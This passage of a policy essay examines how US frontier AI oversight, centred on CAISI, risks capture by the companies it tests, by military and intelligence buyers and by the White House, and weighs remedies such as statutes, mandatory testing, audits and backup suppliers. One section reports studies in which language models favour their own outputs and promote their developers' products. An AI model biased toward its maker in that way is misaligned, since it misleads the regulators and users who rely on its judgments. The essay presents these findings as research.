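The US body closest to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models but can't order a company to change one. The government has renamed it, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Its duties include serving as "industry's primary point of contact" and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, it both promotes its industry and works on safety.

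CAISI also works for a buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA). Under an agreement described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, CAISI helps evaluate models for GSA's USAi platform. GSA wants the partnership to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Testing a product before buying it is sensible and may catch flaws that would affect other users, but it also gives the testers a reason to care how quickly agencies adopt AI.

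The military and intelligence agencies have a more direct role. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models the voluntary reviews cover. The NSA had won an exception that let it keep using Anthropic's Mythos. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

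The NSA is a reasonable choice to judge a model's hacking abilities, because few other agencies know as much about hacking or can run classified tests. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for the most dangerous models.

The White House has also taken more control of CAISI. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that by October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the change had raised concerns about the center's independence. The White House also oversees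 the Pentagon, so a dispute between CAISI as tester and the Pentagon as customer would now reach the president's staff sooner.

A newer plan would give an intelligence official a say over how the companies regulate themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump published an accord of voluntary commitments on AI safety practices, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security. The agencies that Clayton coordinates use these companies' models.

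Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the approach a positive step in many ways. Companies know their own models best, and they could update a shared standard faster than Congress could amend a law. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the companies broke their own standard, the official best placed to object would also be in charge of some of the government customers that depend on them most.

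### Access by consent

No federal law entitles CAISI to test a model before release. It began with voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which NIST announced under the center's former name in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its May 2026 agreements with three more companies allow tests in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

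CAISI depends on AI companies even if it never uses their products, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model for evaluation. Companies have evidently been willing to cooperate, but one that disliked a critical evaluation could refuse the next.

That could make the center reluctant to publish criticism. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because later that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. NIST's news list includes recent assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but no similar series on the American models that agencies buy. CAISI's duties include assessing foreign models, and it can download open ones without anyone's permission, so this pattern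 doesn't prove that the center is protecting American suppliers.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which also needs companies' consent, developed inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. From 2024 the department was responsible for digital government too, which put the institute close to civilian buyers of AI, though it was further from military buyers than its American counterpart was.

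### Staff who know the companies

Both institutions need people who understand how companies build frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Such hires have knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but they may also have friends at their former companies, feel loyal to them, or hope to return for a much higher salary.

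Excluding people who have worked for AI firms can disrupt an agency's leadership, as it did at CAISI in the United States. The White House removed Collin Burns as the center's director after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks, Mitchell reported, but the center still had no permanent leader in November. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court when it removed Burns, so politics may have mattered more than concern about conflicts of interest.

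### What researchers have found about capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees in place of the public. The best-known study of it in American AI policy dates from before the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence the rules. The experts worried mainly about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. These were the channels they mentioned most often:

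| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts show what worried a small group of experts, not how often companies succeeded. None of the six channels is government purchasing, so companies could capture a regulator whose government had never bought their products. Separating the regulator from the buyers would leave all six channels open.

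Later work focuses on the regulator's need for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know little about AI turn to the dominant companies for expertise, even though those companies have their own interests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Comments leave a written record, so researchers can at least check who made a claim and whether others challenged it.

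Secrecy removes that check. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, warned that sharing the government's August review framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture. They accepted that officials might need to keep some parts confidential.

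*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that groups other than AI companies might also capture a central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may want rules that protect their jobs from AI. A regulator free of the Pentagon's influence could still serve one of these groups.

### When regulators use the companies' models

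A regulator can also become a customer. If its staff used Claude to read incident reports and draft decisions, a rule that took Claude off the market would slow the regulator's own work. The regulator would have this reason to avoid such a rule even if it were independent of the Pentagon. Its staff might also reveal what they were investigating by typing questions into a service run by the company under investigation.

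A subtler danger is that a model might favor its maker. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked models and people to choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers cautioned that they had too little data to be sure of a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models favored their own summaries more strongly as they got better at recognizing them.

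A model that prefers its own writing won't necessarily protect the company that made it. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for such protection with *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts that they used to look for manipulative behavior in models from five companies. Some models promoted their developers' products over competitors'. Language models graded the answers, so the measurements may contain some of the same bias.

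These studies cover older models, and none tested how a model assesses a safety violation by its own developer. A regulator could run that test by giving several companies' models the same case file, changing only the name of the accused company, and comparing the results. It could also run an open model on its own computers for sensitive work, though that model might be less capable.

### What each remedy changes

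The table shows the effect of four changes to the earlier invented example, in which B is 100, p is 0.5, L is 20 and T is 6. Each cell gives the loss the decision-maker counts and whether the rule goes ahead.

| Change | If delay costs the government 50 | If delay costs it 110 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110, no | 170, no |
| A statute cuts p to 0.1 | 62, yes | 122, no |
| A ready substitute cuts T to 1 | 60, yes | 120, no |
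| Testing raises the estimate of B to 150 | 110, yes | 170, no |
| A separate regulator has a w of 0.5 | 55, yes | 85, yes |

In the right-hand column, separation is the only remedy that lets the rule pass. But the government loses 110 from the delay alone in that case, more than the rule's benefit of 100, so a rule that passes because the regulator ignores half the losses could do more harm than good. In the left-hand column, where the rule is worth having and only the supplier's threat blocks it, all four remedies help.

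### Duties in statute

A law can reduce p, the chance that a company answers a rule by withdrawing, because a company gains little by threatening officials who have no power to waive its duties. The company can still threaten Congress while lawmakers write the bill, and the law doesn't reduce what the government loses from a delay. The usual objection to writing technical duties into law is that they soon become outdated, since lawmakers may take years to amend them.

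States have acted before Congress, with Illinois joining California and New York in passing a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In Congress, senators negotiated a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In a coalition letter, ARI (2026) asked senators to let states add stronger rules and to have the government, not the companies, set the standards. A Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

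### Mandatory access and outside auditors

Mandatory testing would improve officials' estimate of B, the benefit of a rule. The estimate could rise or fall, since a test might show that a model officials feared is harmless. Mandatory testing would also let CAISI criticize a company publicly without worrying that the company might refuse the next test.

Congress has considered both stronger and weaker versions. A House draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would only let the commerce secretary study whether to move CAISI or give it more authority. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) covers CAISI under the heading of voluntary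 standards.

The government would have to pay for testers and secure computers. The Congressional Research Service points out that the June order relied on existing funds and left unclear how agencies would pay for some of their new tasks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be a target for hackers. This is the main objection to mandatory access, and it is serious because hackers have often broken into federal systems.

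Private auditors could do some of the work of checking companies' safety claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside experts confidential information for this purpose, including model internals, training records and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance. They consider the first to be the best current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more access and covers the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels.

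The audited company usually pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company, which collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and other ways to pay auditors. Their plan needs many more qualified auditors, who would have to come from the same small pool of people that companies and governments already compete for.

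### A second supplier with a rehearsed exit

A tested substitute reduces T, the time a replacement takes. With the invented values of p and L above, each month saved is worth 10, so cutting the seven months that the Pentagon needed to replace Claude to one would be worth 60. To keep a substitute ready, the government would have to pay for two sets of licenses, keep two systems secure and interrupt normal work for rehearsals. If that cost more than 60, the government would do better to accept the risk.

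Another objection is that officials may not follow a plan in a crisis. Swiss officials had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but chose a different course when the crisis came. A rehearsal in which staff did their actual work with the substitute for a week would be more convincing than a written plan.

### Public model-building capacity

A government that could build its own models would have a supplier that couldn't withdraw. That would lower T, and also L if the public model were already in use. Engineers who built models for the state could also help a regulator judge companies' claims. Sitaraman and Pascal made both arguments in their 2024 case for public AI.

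Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, thinks Sitaraman and Pascal badly underestimate the difficulty. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure, and so has a professional stake in the private industry, but also has experience of government supercomputing. Lockwood sees staffing as the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff," but engineers with these skills can earn far more at a leading AI company. Higher pay alone would not be enough, because these engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers.

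Most of the money would go to duplicating existing data centers and models, not to the public services that Sitaraman and Pascal have in mind. Anthropic's commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing give some idea of what it costs to stay at the frontier. Lockwood adds that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already get advanced computing through contractors and partnerships, and that much of the software behind AI is open for governments to use and improve.

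Lockwood is less persuasive in doubting that a major technology company would ever withhold an important service over a disagreement with the government, because Google had already left Project Maven. But the objections about cost and staffing are strong enough that a public frontier model is unlikely. A smaller team running and adapting open models would cost much less. It could keep essential work going during a dispute, though at a lower standard, and give the regulator some expertise of its own.

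Government-owned models would also bring back the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission into separate agencies for research and regulation. An agency that had spent billions on a model would want people to use it, and might resist a safety rule that delayed the next one. The regulator could borrow that agency's engineers, but it would need authority over the agency's models and would have to report to a different official.
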